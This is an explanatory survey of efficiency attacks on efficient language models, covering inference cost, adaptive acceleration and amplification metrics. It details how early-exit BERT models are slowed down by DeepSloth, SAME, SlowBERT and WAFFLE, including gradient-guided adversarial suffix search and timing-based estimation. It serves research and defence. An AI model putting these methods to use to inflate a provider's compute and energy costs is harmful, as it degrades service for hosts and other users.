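# Energy and compute cost as an attack surface in efficient language models

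## How language models spend computation and how they are made cheaper

A large language model is a neural network that reads a piece of text and writes a continuation. Running a trained model to answer requests, known as inference, takes hardware time and electricity, and engineers have found many ways to make it more efficient. Many of these methods do less computation on inputs that look easy, so whoever writes the input can influence how much computation the model does and can sometimes eliminate the saving. An *efficiency attack* is an input, or a change to a model's training data or weights (the numbers set by training), meant to make inference use more hardware time or electricity. The model's answer may still be good. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, contrast this with ordinary denial of service, which floods a server with traffic. In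 an efficiency attack, a single well-formed request of normal size can trigger far more computation than its length suggests.

### From prompt to answer

A model reads and writes text in *tokens*, each a short word or a fragment of a longer one. The small models in Kaplan's *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) have between 24 and 32 *layers*, repeated blocks of arithmetic that the text passes through in order. One pass through all the layers is a *forward pass*. At the end of it, a large multiplication called the unembedding turns the network's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which may hold 150,000 of them, and the software picks one. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, the unembedding takes about as much computation as five layers. An ordinary model uses the same number of layers for every token, whether it is a "the" in a stock phrase or the last digit of a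 sum.

A language model answers a request in two phases. In *prefill*, it processes all the tokens of the prompt together. In *decoding*, it writes the answer one token at a time, with a new forward pass for each, because every token depends on the ones before it. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, describe prefill as often compute-bound, meaning limited by the speed of arithmetic, and decoding as memory-bound, meaning limited by how fast data arrives from memory.

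Some of that data is the model's own weights, and the rest is the *KV cache*. Each layer has an attention operation that lets a token draw on earlier tokens, using two vectors for each earlier token, a key and a value. The software stores these vectors to avoid recomputing them at every step, so the cache grows with every token read or written. Its final size is unknown at the start. *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems* (Pan and Li, 2025) explains that the length of an answer depends on the content of the prompt, so the resources a request needs are unknown beforehand and can vary enormously, even between similar prompts. This is true even without an acceleration method.

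Hosts, the companies that run the hardware, get around the memory bottleneck by *batching*, which means decoding many requests in the same step so that one fetch of the weights serves all of them. Liu, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX*, timed Llama-2-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, on a recent Nvidia chip. A decoding step took 25.4 milliseconds with 16 requests in the batch and 28.1 milliseconds with 47, so the larger batch produced nearly three times as many tokens in about a tenth more time. Memory limits the size of a batch, since every request needs its own KV cache, and a request with a very long answer takes up room that several short ones could have used.

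### Four measures of cost

"Cost" can mean four things here:

- *arithmetic operations*, which researchers usually count as floating-point operations, or FLOPs;
- *time*, either the wait for one user (latency) or the rate at which a machine delivers tokens (throughput);
- *energy*, in joules or watt-hours;
- *money*, which for a host is hardware and electricity and for a customer is usually a price per token.

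*SoK*, a survey of efficiency attacks by Rathnasuriya, Li and colleagues, defines the attacker's aim as maximising energy use, delay or the number of operations. The choice of measure matters because an attack that greatly increases one can have little effect on another.

Because of the memory bottleneck, the number of operations can increase without a proportional increase in time. In the batching example above, the extra arithmetic for 31 more requests fitted almost entirely into time that the chip would otherwise have spent waiting for weights. This is becoming more common as arithmetic speed grows faster than memory bandwidth. By Ma and Patterson's figures, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips (at 64-bit precision) rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. Gu and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a rise in operations means an equal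 rise in delay.

Faster decoding often uses less energy, since a machine that finishes sooner can stop drawing power sooner, but it can also use more. *Benchmarking the Energy Savings with Speculative Decoding Strategies* (Dutta, Koley and colleagues, 2026) tested speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them. On grade-school mathematics problems, one such set-up with the 7-billion-weight model Vicuna-7B ran 1.19 times as fast as plain decoding but used about 30 percent more energy. The extra energy went into running a second model and into bookkeeping on the processor and in memory. Better drafting methods saved both time and energy on the same model. The tests ran one request at a time on a workstation card, which is not how a large host works.

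Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, give a more general reason. A chip draws *static power* whatever it is doing, plus *dynamic power* that depends on its activity, so an underused chip wastes energy. They compared models stored in 16-bit numbers with 8-bit versions, which should use less energy. Whether they did depended on the batch size, the number of requests processed together. At batch sizes of 8 to 16, the 8-bit version used more energy in all seven comparisons, by a median of 30 percent. At batch sizes of 65 to 256, it used less in eleven of twelve.

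Money diverges from energy for a different reason: providers charge by the token, but a chip consumes energy for as long as a batch occupies it. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, model the energy of a batch that writes *N* tokens per request as

*E*(*N*) = *E*<sub>fixed</sub> + *N* × *E*<sub>step</sub>

where the fixed part covers reading the prompts and setting up, and the step part is the energy of producing one more token for every request in the batch. Dividing by the number of tokens spreads the fixed part more thinly as answers lengthen. With a 1-billion-weight Llama model, 16 requests and prompts of about 4,000 tokens, going from 10 output tokens to 512 cut the energy per token from 7.46 to 0.72 joules. Total energy rose from 1.19 to 5.93 kilojoules. An operator who watched only joules per token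 would have recorded a tenfold improvement while the electricity use went up fivefold.

For ordinary requests, decoding uses most of the energy. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports that prefill uses a negligible share and that energy use rises almost linearly with output length, by about 1.72 joules per token on one older Nvidia card. Reasoning models generate many more tokens because they write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Across the models that Chung and colleagues measured, solving hard science questions with reasoning switched on took an average of 4,625 joules per response, compared with 184 for casual conversation. The responses were about ten times as long, and each token also took more energy because the long KV caches kept batches small.

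Published energy figures also depend on what the measurer includes. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant uses 0.24 watt-hours, a figure that includes host computers, idle spare machines and cooling. Counting only the AI chips, in the most efficient tenth of data centres, gave 0.10 watt-hours. The paper uses the median because a small share of prompts, some of them with very high token counts, uses a disproportionate amount of energy and raises the mean. The median is sensible for describing a typical user but is a poor guide to exposure, because efficiency attacks aim to produce these high-energy prompts and the host pays for the electricity they use.

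### Fixed and input-adaptive acceleration

*Fixed acceleration* reduces the compute or energy a model uses by the same amount for every input of a given size. Pruning deletes weights or whole components that contribute little. Quantization stores and multiplies numbers with fewer bits, as in the 8-bit models above. The host can also serve a smaller model, often one trained to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation; Elsworth and colleagues give Google's Gemini Flash models as an example. A prompt cannot restore deleted weights or turn an 8-bit multiplication into a 16-bit one, so it cannot undo the reduction at each step. It can still affect how many steps the model runs, because it affects the length of the answer.

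*Input-adaptive acceleration* varies the amount of computation with the input, so the saving depends partly on which inputs the model receives. Kaplan's experiments found a large difference between tasks, with no attacker involved. They used early exit, in which a model produces a token from an intermediate layer when it seems confident enough and skips the layers above. With the exit halfway up a 28-layer model and the same required level of agreement with the full model, 96 percent of tokens could exit early on arithmetic word problems, compared with 8 percent on explanations in Chinese.

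Six families of method recur in the research on efficiency attacks, and they differ a good deal in how widely hosts use them.

Speculative decoding is the best established of these methods. A fast *drafter* proposes several tokens, and the full *target model* checks them in one forward pass and keeps those that pass. *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025), by Meta's engineers, calls it a standard method and reports speed-ups of 1.4 to 2.0 times at large batch sizes in production. Google uses it too. Recent drafters give larger speed-ups on a lightly loaded machine. Zeng and Zanette's *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think* (2026) reports that the drafter EAGLE-4 made a 27-billion-weight Qwen model about 3.2 times as fast when it served one request at a time. The gain shrinks as batches grow because rejected guesses take computing time that other requests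 need. On one 8-billion-weight model, Liu, Yu and colleagues measured a speed-up of 1.73 times with one request and 1.21 times with a batch of 128 (*Speculative Decoding*, 2026).

Expert routing is also common. A mixture-of-experts model splits part of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and a gate sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts per layer, and Google builds its Gemini models this way. Chung and colleagues found that a Qwen model of this kind, with 30 billion weights of which about 3 billion are active for any token, used roughly 3.6 times less energy per token than an ordinary model of similar total size. Expert routing fits only partly in the input-adaptive group, because the number of experts per token is usually constant. The input changes which experts run and how evenly the load is spread across the hardware.

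Adaptive reasoning length has become a selling point. The model determines how many intermediate steps to write before answering, based on its own assessment of the request. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Adaptive thinking* says its Claude models determine whether to reason and how much. Customers can adjust this with an effort setting. According to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, Claude almost always reasons at the default level and may skip reasoning on simpler problems at lower levels.

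Model selection comes in two forms. A *router* picks a model before any of them answers. A *cascade* first tries a model that uses less compute and passes the request to one that uses more if the answer seems unreliable, a step known as escalation. Elsworth and colleagues include models for "prompt routing tasks" among those behind the Gemini app, so Google uses some form of routing in production, although they do not describe how it works. There is less public evidence that large services use cascades.

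Early exit remains mostly a research method, in large part because of batching. If even one token in a batch needs the upper layers, the chip must fetch their weights anyway. Liu, Alexander and colleagues simulated a favourable case in which 90 percent of tokens exit after a quarter of the layers. A single request would finish about 3.1 times as fast, but in a batch on Llama-2-70B, letting each token skip layers independently gained at most 7 percent. Their serving system, DREX, recovered much of the lost speedup by holding unfinished tokens until they could be processed together, and reached a 2.2-fold speedup. But they concede that tokens in existing early-exit models exit this often only with a large loss of quality.

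Token dropping, the last of the six, discards tokens partway through the layers if they seem unimportant, so later layers process fewer of them. There are few published accounts of its use in large commercial language services. Attack results for early exit and token dropping therefore apply mainly to systems that people might build, or to small models running on phones and laptops, where Kaplan expects early exit to be most useful.

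### What an attacker knows, and how a search for text works

How much harm an attacker can do depends on their access to the model. Gu and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. A *white-box* attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in any internal number would change the result. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it. A *grey-box* attacker knows the architecture but not the exact weights. A *black-box* attacker can only send inputs and observe what comes back. That may be enough, because commercial interfaces report token counts and researchers have built attacks that use only response time. Rathnasuriya and colleagues add attackers who act earlier, by poisoning the training data or the model itself.

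White-box access is valuable mainly because it gives the attacker gradients, which make searching for text practical by narrowing down the candidates. Suppose the attacker wants an *adversarial suffix*, a short string that increases the computation a model uses on whatever text it follows. With 150,000 possible tokens, a ten-token suffix has more than 10<sup>51</sup> versions, too many to try.

The attacker begins with a score *J* that changes smoothly and tends to rise with cost. The cost itself seldom qualifies, since a count of layers or output tokens moves in whole steps. A stand-in might be the model's uncertainty at an early exit, or how improbable the model makes the special token that ends an answer. Next comes an arbitrary starting suffix. Inside the model every token is a vector, its embedding, and one backward pass through the network gives the gradient of *J* with respect to the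 embedding at each position of the suffix. For a swap of the current token *s* for another token *v* at some position, the expected gain is approximately

Δ*J* ≈ (*e*(*v*) − *e*(*s*)) · ∇*J*

where *e* is the embedding and ∇*J* the gradient at that position. This is cheap to compute for the whole vocabulary at once. It is also crude, because a gradient describes tiny changes and swapping a token is a big one. So the attacker treats the formula as a way of drawing up a shortlist, runs the model on the shortlisted suffixes, keeps the one with the highest real score and starts again. Adding up the score over many different texts steers the search toward a suffix that works on all of them.

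Without the weights, an attacker can run this search on a similar open model, the surrogate, and try the result on the real target, though it may not work there. The attacker can instead use trial and error on the target itself, keeping any change that raises the reported token count or the delay, but this takes many more queries. A suffix that took days to find can be sent again with almost no effort. Gu and colleagues recommend that researchers report the resources used to develop an attack separately from those used each time it is sent.

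## What it means for low cost to be robust

*Efficiency robustness* is how well a system keeps its energy and compute use low when someone chooses inputs to raise it. A published speed-up is usually an average over inputs that were not designed to do this, so it is a poor guide to efficiency robustness.

### The definition

Rathnasuriya and colleagues treat an efficiency attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker starts from an ordinary input *x*, makes a change *δ* to it and tries to

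maximise *C*(*N*, *H*, *x* + *δ*), subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* and *x* + *δ* ∈ *X*

where *C* is the cost of running the model *N* on the hardware *H*, in operations, time or energy. ‖*δ*‖ is the size of the change, *ε* is an upper limit on that size, and *X* is the set of inputs that the system accepts. The low cost is robust if even the attacker's best *δ* leaves the cost close to *C*(*N*, *H*, *x*).

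The formula includes the hardware because the same operations take different amounts of time and energy on different machines. *AESOP* (2026), which studies attacks on chains of several models, uses operation counts as its main measure for this reason. The choice of measure can change a result considerably. In *Exploiting Efficiency Vulnerabilities in Dynamic Deep Learning Systems*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2025) attacked a 3-billion-weight LLaMA model on a translation task. Changing words, with the smallest budget they tried and no access to the weights, raised the number of operations by 46 percent on average, but raised latency and energy by about 154 percent.

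For an image, *δ* is usually a shift in pixel values too faint for a person to notice. For text, it might be the number of changed words or the length of an added suffix. The reason to limit its size is less obvious when someone writes the whole prompt and has no original to stay close to, but the limit still keeps the comparison fair, because longer text takes more compute to process anyway. Gu and colleagues count extra work as amplification only if the input matches an ordinary one in visible size and request settings, which excludes oversized inputs. They also exclude naturally hard questions.

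*MOAT* (2026), a paper on image models, has a narrower definition. It calls a model efficiency-vulnerable if a small change can raise its cost to roughly that of the dense model, the version without shortcuts, with little or no damage to the output. An attack that cancelled half of the saving would not qualify, even though it would noticeably raise the host's electricity bill. The maximisation is more useful because it yields a quantity.

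### Where the extra work comes from

Rathnasuriya and colleagues sort attacks by which part of the computation varies:

- *Work per pass.* The model uses more or fewer layers, or processes more or fewer tokens, within one forward pass. Early exit and token dropping belong here.
- *Number of passes.* A language model runs until it produces the token that ends the answer, so an attacker who makes that token less likely gets more passes.
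- *Number of outputs.* An object detector draws a variable number of boxes around things in an image, and later software must process every box.

Rathnasuriya and Yang add gating, where a light classifier or a confidence threshold at the entrance to a system determines whether an input gets heavy computation. Routers and cascades work this way.

Speculative decoding does not quite fit the scheme. When the target model rejects more of the drafter's guesses, it needs more passes to write an answer of the same length. Jones, Yuan and Maffeis (2026) point out in *Speedbumps* that an attack that forces rejections raises the cost of each token, while a length attack raises the number of tokens, so the two effects may multiply. Twice as many tokens at one and a half times the cost each would triple the total cost. Forcing rejections also raises the cost of an answer that is already at its maximum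 length, which a length attack cannot extend.

Gu and colleagues describe most of these attacks as *intermediate-work amplification*, in which a stage of the system receives more objects than an ordinary input of the same kind would send it. These objects may be bounding boxes, retained tokens, expert assignments or reasoning steps. The amount of extra work depends on the stage. The usual method for removing overlapping boxes compares them with one another, so its work grows roughly with the square of their number. Decoding work grows only in proportion to the number of steps, so an attacker has to add many steps to do much harm.

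They also separate the compute-heavy stage from the attacker's route to it. A crafted prompt, a planted document, poisoned training data and a few flipped bits in memory can all make a model write far too much. A prompt filter can't detect the last two, but a limit on output tokens stops all four. Their account has a practical advantage over a list of adaptive methods because it identifies a quantity that an operator can count and cap.

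### The argument, premise by premise

The case that adaptive efficiency creates an attack surface is short:

1. The method saves work by spending less on some inputs than on others.
2. A signal that is cheap to compute determines which inputs get less.
3. The sender influences that signal.
4. Therefore the sender influences the cost.

*A Survey of Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer* (2026) draws the strong conclusion that if a method ties computation to smooth signals from an image's content, the amount of computation becomes as steerable as the model's answer. Gu and colleagues argue more cautiously that dependence on the input is enough only when there is a relationship that the attacker can control. Their version is better because each premise has exceptions.

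Input-adaptive methods, by definition, use less compute on some inputs than on others. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) sorts eleven methods by whether their timing depends on the data. It does for speculative decoding, its relatives and a method that skips layers for some tokens, but not for distillation, quantization or a memory-saving way of computing attention. Expert routing meets this condition only in part, because mainly the waiting time varies. Length attacks do not require it, since they also work on a model with no acceleration.

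A perfect test of whether an input needs the full model would generally require running the full model, which would eliminate the savings. Designers therefore use an approximate signal, such as the probability of the most likely token at an intermediate layer. These signals are sometimes wrong, and an attacker can search for easy text that is misclassified as hard.

In speculative decoding, by contrast, the target model checks every proposed token that it keeps, so an attacker has no mistaken estimate to exploit and must make the drafter and the target actually disagree. The argument still holds, because it requires only that the text affects how often they agree. The remedy differs, because a better estimate of difficulty would help an early-exit model that misjudges easy text but not a drafter facing text it cannot predict.

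The sender of an input can influence how much compute a model uses to process it. In some image models, each token collects a "halting score" at every layer and drops out once the sum is high enough. The scores are smooth functions of the pixels, so a slight change to the image can lower them and keep tokens active for more layers without changing the predicted label. Text is harder to adjust. Attackers can apply gradient methods directly to images because pixel values are continuous, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. For text, they have to swap tokens and test the results.

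Influence can also be weak for reasons that have nothing to do with gradients:

- The sender may control only part of the text. In Jones and colleagues' set-up the attacker writes a document, which an application inserts into a fixed prompt. The attacker cannot touch the instructions around it.
- The sender may not know the model. NIST describes energy-latency attacks, another name for efficiency attacks, as needing only the ability to send queries. Rathnasuriya and Yang found that most published methods in fact assume full access to the model. Gu and colleagues report a re-test by Monteuuis and colleagues of four attacks on object detectors, in which none carried over to other versions or sizes of the same detector.
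- The answer may have to look normal. When Jones and colleagues made their attack preserve the quality of the output, it lost most of its effect.
- The signal may not come from the text. If a host sets the amount of computation by the customer's chosen plan, the wording of a prompt gives an attacker nothing to work on.

**From signal to cost.** An attacker can succeed against one component and barely affect the request. Suppose a stage takes a fraction *f* of the ordinary running time and the attack slows it by a factor *A*. If the stages run one after another, Gu and colleagues give the slowdown of the whole as

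1 + *f*(*A* − 1)

A fivefold slowdown of a stage that takes 20 percent of the time makes the whole request 1.8 times as slow. SlowTrack, an attack on the camera software of self-driving cars, slowed the object-tracking stage about 454-fold on average and the whole camera pipeline about 28-fold. The pipeline slowdown is still severe, but it is much smaller because tracking normally takes a few percent of the pipeline's time.

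Even a real rise in energy or compute use may not benefit the sender. People who run a model on their own laptop would only slow themselves down, and customers who pay by the token would pay for the extra tokens in a length attack. The incentive is clearer when somebody else pays. Jones and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that hides a suffix in an article, which another company's summarising service later processes. Their kind of attack can also help a malicious paying customer, because it can raise the host's computing time per token, which per-token billing does not reflect.

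Some attacks take too much computing to be worth carrying out. Gu and colleagues cite an attack on spiking neural networks, a low-power design, that took about four minutes on a data-centre chip for each input. The attack's designers judged it impractical against a live stream.

### How it differs from neighbouring problems

Most research on adversarial inputs concerns changes that make a model give a wrong answer. NIST classes those as violations of *integrity*, and puts energy-latency attacks under *availability*, meaning timely and reliable service for users. Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) observe in *Energy-Latency Attacks* that attackers can adapt many existing adversarial techniques by changing the objective they optimise, and that energy-latency attacks depend more closely on the model's architecture and on the software and hardware around it.

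An attack can increase a model's energy and compute use without reducing its accuracy, so an operator who monitors only accuracy may miss it. Often, though, an attack does both. In one test by Rathnasuriya and colleagues, an attack on the efficiency of an image classifier with early exits cut a score for the usefulness of the exits from 0.54 to 0.01, and cut accuracy from 78 to 20 percent. Gu and colleagues cite a study of the language model BERT with early exits, in which ordinary attacks on accuracy also slowed the model. *Dynamic Neural Network is All You Need* (2023) examines whether inputs built to fool a fixed model also make an adaptive one use more energy and compute.

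If a model's running time depends on the text, someone who can measure the time can learn something about the text. Carlini and Nasr recorded only when each piece of a language model's answer arrived in its encrypted traffic with a user. On open-source systems they could identify the topic of a conversation, such as medical advice or coding help, with more than 90 percent precision. On ChatGPT and Claude they could tell certain messages apart or infer the user's language.

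This is a breach of privacy that doesn't require the eavesdropper to add work or send anything. It is also evidence that the timing of large commercial services has depended on the text, but not that an attacker can increase the time. The two problems also need different defences. Capping the work a request can do limits its cost, but an eavesdropper can still read the variation below the cap. Making every request take the same time would remove the leak, but would also give up the faster responses.

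Operators respond to ordinary denial-of-service flooding by limiting how many requests each sender can make. An efficiency attack can create the same load with fewer requests. If a service allows an account 100 requests a minute and an attacker can triple the computation each one requires, those 100 requests create the same load as 300 ordinary ones.

Without a limit on requests, the same attacker could send 300 ordinary ones and skip the research. A small factor is therefore useful mainly when requests are limited, or when the attacker sends none and instead plants text for other people's applications to read. An attacker could also combine the attack with a large number of requests.

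The most closely related attack is an older one on ordinary software, called an algorithmic-complexity attack. A *hash table* stores items in numbered buckets and picks the bucket for each item with a quick calculation. Finding an item is fast as long as the items are spread across the buckets. If they all land in one bucket, the program has to search a long list every time.

Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, computed strings that would collide in this way and loaded them into the programming language Perl. Loading them took almost two hours, while similar strings that did not collide took about two seconds. *SlowFuzz* (Petsios and colleagues, 2017) states the general condition that such attacks are possible when a program's worst case uses far more resources than its average case and a user controls the input. *HotFuzz* (2020) notes that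 an attacker can succeed with an input that is bad enough, even if it is not the true worst case.

Gu and colleagues regard efficiency attacks as algorithmic complexity attacks on learned systems. Crosby and Wallach's conditions for a successful attack on a hash table do look similar: the attacker must know the hash function, be able to supply or predict its input, and get enough of that input to the victim. The attack could fail if the program limited the size of its table. The Apache web server, for example, accepted at most 100 header fields per request by default, too few for the slow search to matter.

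The analogy does not extend to the remedy. Crosby and Wallach recommended *universal hashing*, which makes the hash function unpredictable to the attacker and runs about as fast as common alternatives. This works because a hash value has no meaning, so one way of scattering the items is as good as another. An early-exit signal, however, has to track how difficult the text is, so replacing it with a secret random one would defeat the attacker but lose most of the benefit of exiting early.

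The attacks also scale differently. Inserting *n* colliding items into a hash table takes work proportional to *n*² instead of the expected *n*, so the attack gets worse as the table grows. For many adaptive models, the extra computation an attack can cause per pass is limited because the model has a fixed number of layers.

### The cost ceiling

The *cost ceiling* is the most energy or computation that one request can use under a system's design and settings. For example, a fixed model might use 100 units of computation on every request of a given size, while an adaptive version averages 40 units on ordinary traffic. In the worst case, the adaptive version takes no shortcuts but still computes the signals it uses to decide whether to take them. This adds 5 units, so its ceiling is 105.

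The *amplification factor* is the energy or compute used under attack divided by the amount used on comparable ordinary inputs. Here no attack can raise it above 105 / 40, or about 2.6. At that limit, a request uses 5 percent more than it would have on the fixed model. A host that bought hardware for an average of 40 may still run short if enough of its traffic is hostile.

If the adaptive method saves a share *s* of the fixed model's cost and its worst-case overhead is a share *o*, the largest possible factor is

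(1 + *o*) / (1 − *s*)

With an overhead of 5 percent, a method that saves 20 percent has a maximum factor of 1.3, and one that saves 90 percent has a maximum of 10.5. The ceiling is 105 units in both cases. The second method looks eight times as fragile only because it saves much more in ordinary use, so on these numbers a host would be right to prefer it.

Gu and colleagues left open whether an attacker could force enough rejections to make speculative decoding slower than plain decoding. A month later, Jones and colleagues showed that some of their attacks do this when the model picks its tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities.

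Limiting the cost of one pass does not limit the cost of a whole request, which also depends on how many tokens the model generates. Suppose the 40 and 105 units are the cost per token, ordinary answers run to 400 tokens and the software allows 4,000. An attacker who could control both the cost per token and the length of the answer would multiply the cost of a request by about 26. Systems that chain several models give an attacker more ways to raise the cost, because the output of one model can determine which others run. *AESOP* (Gu et al.) reports an attack that raised the operation count of one such chain up to 2,407-fold when it chose the most expensive path through the system. On the same inputs, the best attack on a single component raised the count 117-fold.

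### How the baseline changes the result

An amplification factor is a ratio, so a researcher can make it larger without changing the attack, simply by dividing by something smaller. Suppose that in the example four out of five ordinary requests cost 25 units and the fifth costs 100, which gives the average of 40. One attacked request, costing 105 units, then produces any of these factors:

| Compared with | Baseline cost | Reported factor |
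|---|---|---|
| The median ordinary request | 25 | 4.2 |
| The average ordinary request | 40 | 2.6 |
| A naturally hard request | 100 | 1.05 |
| The fixed model | 100 | 1.05 |

Each of these baselines has a valid use. The average is right for a host planning capacity, because total load is a sum over requests. The fixed model is right for deciding whether to adopt the method. The median describes how much energy and compute a typical user's request would have used.

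Gu and colleagues recommend the median, over a set of ordinary inputs that match the attack in task, length, model, settings, batch size and hardware:

amplification factor = *M*(attacked input) / median of *M*(matched ordinary inputs)

where *M* is whatever the researcher measures. If the attacker altered an existing text, the original version serves as the baseline. They also warn against choosing the comparison set by any quantity that the attack affects. Ordinary requests with answers as long as the attacked ones would hide a length attack completely.

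Published figures often depart from this. The largest in circulation is a 6,000-fold slowdown of Microsoft's translation service, caused by "sponge examples" (inputs designed to use up energy and time). It is measured from a response time of one millisecond. ReasoningBomb, an attack that makes reasoning models think for too long, has a headline ratio of 286.7, which is the length of the model's output divided by the length of the attacker's prompt. Compared with ordinary queries, the increase is six- to sevenfold.

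The slowdown reported for DeepSloth, an attack on image classifiers with early exits, depends on the baseline. In tests on a model split between a small device and the cloud, the attack forced nearly every input on to the cloud part, raising average latency to about 11 milliseconds on each of two image collections. Ordinary inputs had taken 0.5 milliseconds on one collection and 7.4 on the other, so the slowdown was 22-fold on the first and 1.5-fold on the second. Gu and colleagues traced the paper's headline figure of "1.5-5×" to a different baseline, the roughly 2 milliseconds that the attacker spends preparing each input. Conference slides by Rathnasuriya and colleagues list what is apparently the same figure as "1.5x to 5x delay", without the baseline.

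## Stopping at an early layer when the model seems confident

The compute an early-exit model spends on an answer can be measured roughly by the number of the layer at which it stops. Most published attacks on early exit in language models target BERT, which Google released in 2018, or a close relative. BERT sorts text into one of a few classes, such as positive and negative film reviews, and does not generate text. The standard version has 12 layers and about 110 million weights, which is very small by current standards.

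### The exit rules

A multi-exit model has a small classifier, called an exit, after each layer. In an early design called DeeBERT, developers train the exits last. *RomeBERT* (2021) describes the procedure: they train BERT on its task using only the classifier at the top, then freeze those weights and train the exits below. When a text arrives, the model works through a short loop:

1. The next layer processes the text.
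2. The exit at that layer gives a probability to each possible answer.
3. The software checks whether those probabilities meet the exit rule.
4. If they do, the model returns the exit's answer and skips the remaining layers. If they don't, the loop starts again. The last layer always answers.

The rule in *DeeBERT* (2020) uses entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are:

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>*k*</sub> ln *p*<sub>*k*</sub>

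where *p*<sub>*k*</sub> is the exit's probability for answer *k*. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when every answer is equally likely. The model stops at the first exit where *H* falls below a threshold, and a higher threshold makes it faster and less accurate. FastBERT, from the same year, uses the same kind of rule but trains its exits to imitate the model's own final classifier. Other designs simply require the top probability to exceed a threshold. With two possible answers this comes to the same thing.

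*SlowBERT* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a review that calls a film "fast, funny, highly enjoyable". The first three exits put the probability of "positive" at 55, 65 and 91 percent, with entropies of 0.69, 0.65 and 0.30. With a confidence threshold of 80 percent, the model stops after the third layer.

A method called PABEE uses *patience* instead. It keeps a counter, adds one whenever an exit gives the same answer as the exit before it, and resets the counter to zero when they disagree. The model stops when the counter reaches a set number, regardless of how confident the exits are.

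### How a small change doubles the work

Suppose a 12-layer model stops at the first exit with at least 90 percent confidence. The table gives invented confidence values for an ordinary text and for an altered version that lowers every exit's confidence by five percentage points.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 56 | 64 | 72 | 80 | 87 | **92** | 93 | 93 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
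| Altered text | 51 | 59 | 67 | 75 | 82 | 87 | 88 | 88 | 89 | 89 | 89 |

The model stops at layer 6 on the ordinary text. On the altered text, its confidence never reaches the 90 percent threshold, so it runs through all 12 layers and may well give the same answer. The work doubles because confidence on the ordinary text levels off just above the threshold. If it had reached 99 percent at layer 8, the same five-point loss would have delayed the exit by only two layers. An attacker therefore has to keep confidence below the threshold at every later exit as well as the one where the model would have stopped.

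Under the patience rule, an attacker can force a text through the whole model by changing the answer at a single exit. With patience set to 6, seven exits in a row must agree, so an easy text leaves at layer 7. If an attacker flips the answer at layer 6 alone, the agreement counter resets there and again at layer 7, when the answer flips back. The counter then reaches only 5 by layer 12, the last layer, so the text never exits early.

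In both cases, the maximum compute is 12 layers plus the exits. The exits add little when each is one simple layer, but some newer designs do more computation there. *ACL* (2026), for example, gives every exit its own small attention layer, which makes the answers from intermediate layers more accurate.

### The first attack, on images

Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, introduced the attack that later work on text builds on. Haque and colleagues had already attacked image models that skip individual layers, but nobody had systematically studied attacks on models with exits. Hong and colleagues tested four such models, with between 6 and 27 exits, on two standard collections of small images.

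They measured the damage with a score called *efficacy*, which is the area under a curve that plots the share of inputs that have left the model against the share of the full computation used so far. It is close to 1 if nearly all inputs leave right away and close to 0 if few leave early.

Ordinary adversarial images, which aim to cause wrong answers, mostly failed to slow these models down, and some sped them up. One attack that sped up a model cut its accuracy from 89 to 10 percent while raising its efficacy from 0.77 to 0.85. The images made the early exits produce wrong answers with high confidence, which still stops the computation.

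Hong and colleagues therefore changed the target. Their attack, DeepSloth, looks for a faint change *v* to the image *x* that minimises

Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *L*(*F*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x* + *v*), *u*)

where *F*<sub>*i*</sub> is the output of exit *i*, *u* is the uniform distribution, which gives every answer the same probability, and *L* measures the distance between them. A uniform output has the highest possible entropy and the lowest possible confidence, so it defeats both kinds of threshold. With full access to the model, and no pixel changed by more than about 3 percent of its range, DeepSloth removed 90 to 100 percent of the efficacy. A single change that the attacker could reuse on any image removed 5 to 45 percent. The attack usually lowered accuracy too, although the basic version does not aim to.

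### Three attacks on text

In 2023 three groups applied the idea to BERT. Words can't be changed by small amounts the way DeepSloth changes pixels, so each group swapped words or characters and kept the swaps that delayed the exit. The groups scored swaps differently.

*Dynamic Transformers Provide a False Sense of Efficiency* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents SAME, an attack that needs the model's weights. Its score combines two goals. The first is to push every exit towards the uniform distribution, as in DeepSloth. The second is to counter patience by making each exit disagree with the one before it. If the two agree, the attack steers the later exit towards its second choice. The score gives more weight to layers that the text has not yet reached, because the attack must next keep the model from stopping there. Chen and colleagues allowed changes to at most 10 percent of the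 words.

SlowBERT can attack a model without access to its weights. It deletes each word in turn to find which ones affect the exit layer most, then replaces those words with misspellings, lookalike characters or near-synonyms. It scores each change mainly by its effect on the exit layer and uses the uncertainty at the exit to break ties. An attacker who cannot see the exit layer estimates it from the response time. Zhang and colleagues sorted the response times into clusters and correctly recovered the number of exits. The estimated exit layer was correct more than 85 percent of the time, even at the deepest layers, where timings vary most.

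*BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (Coalson, Ritter and colleagues, 2023) presents WAFFLE, which modifies existing attacks on accuracy by replacing their score with one that measures how close the predicted probabilities at all exits are to uniform. WAFFLE also rejects any word swap that changes the text's meaning too much, as measured by another model.

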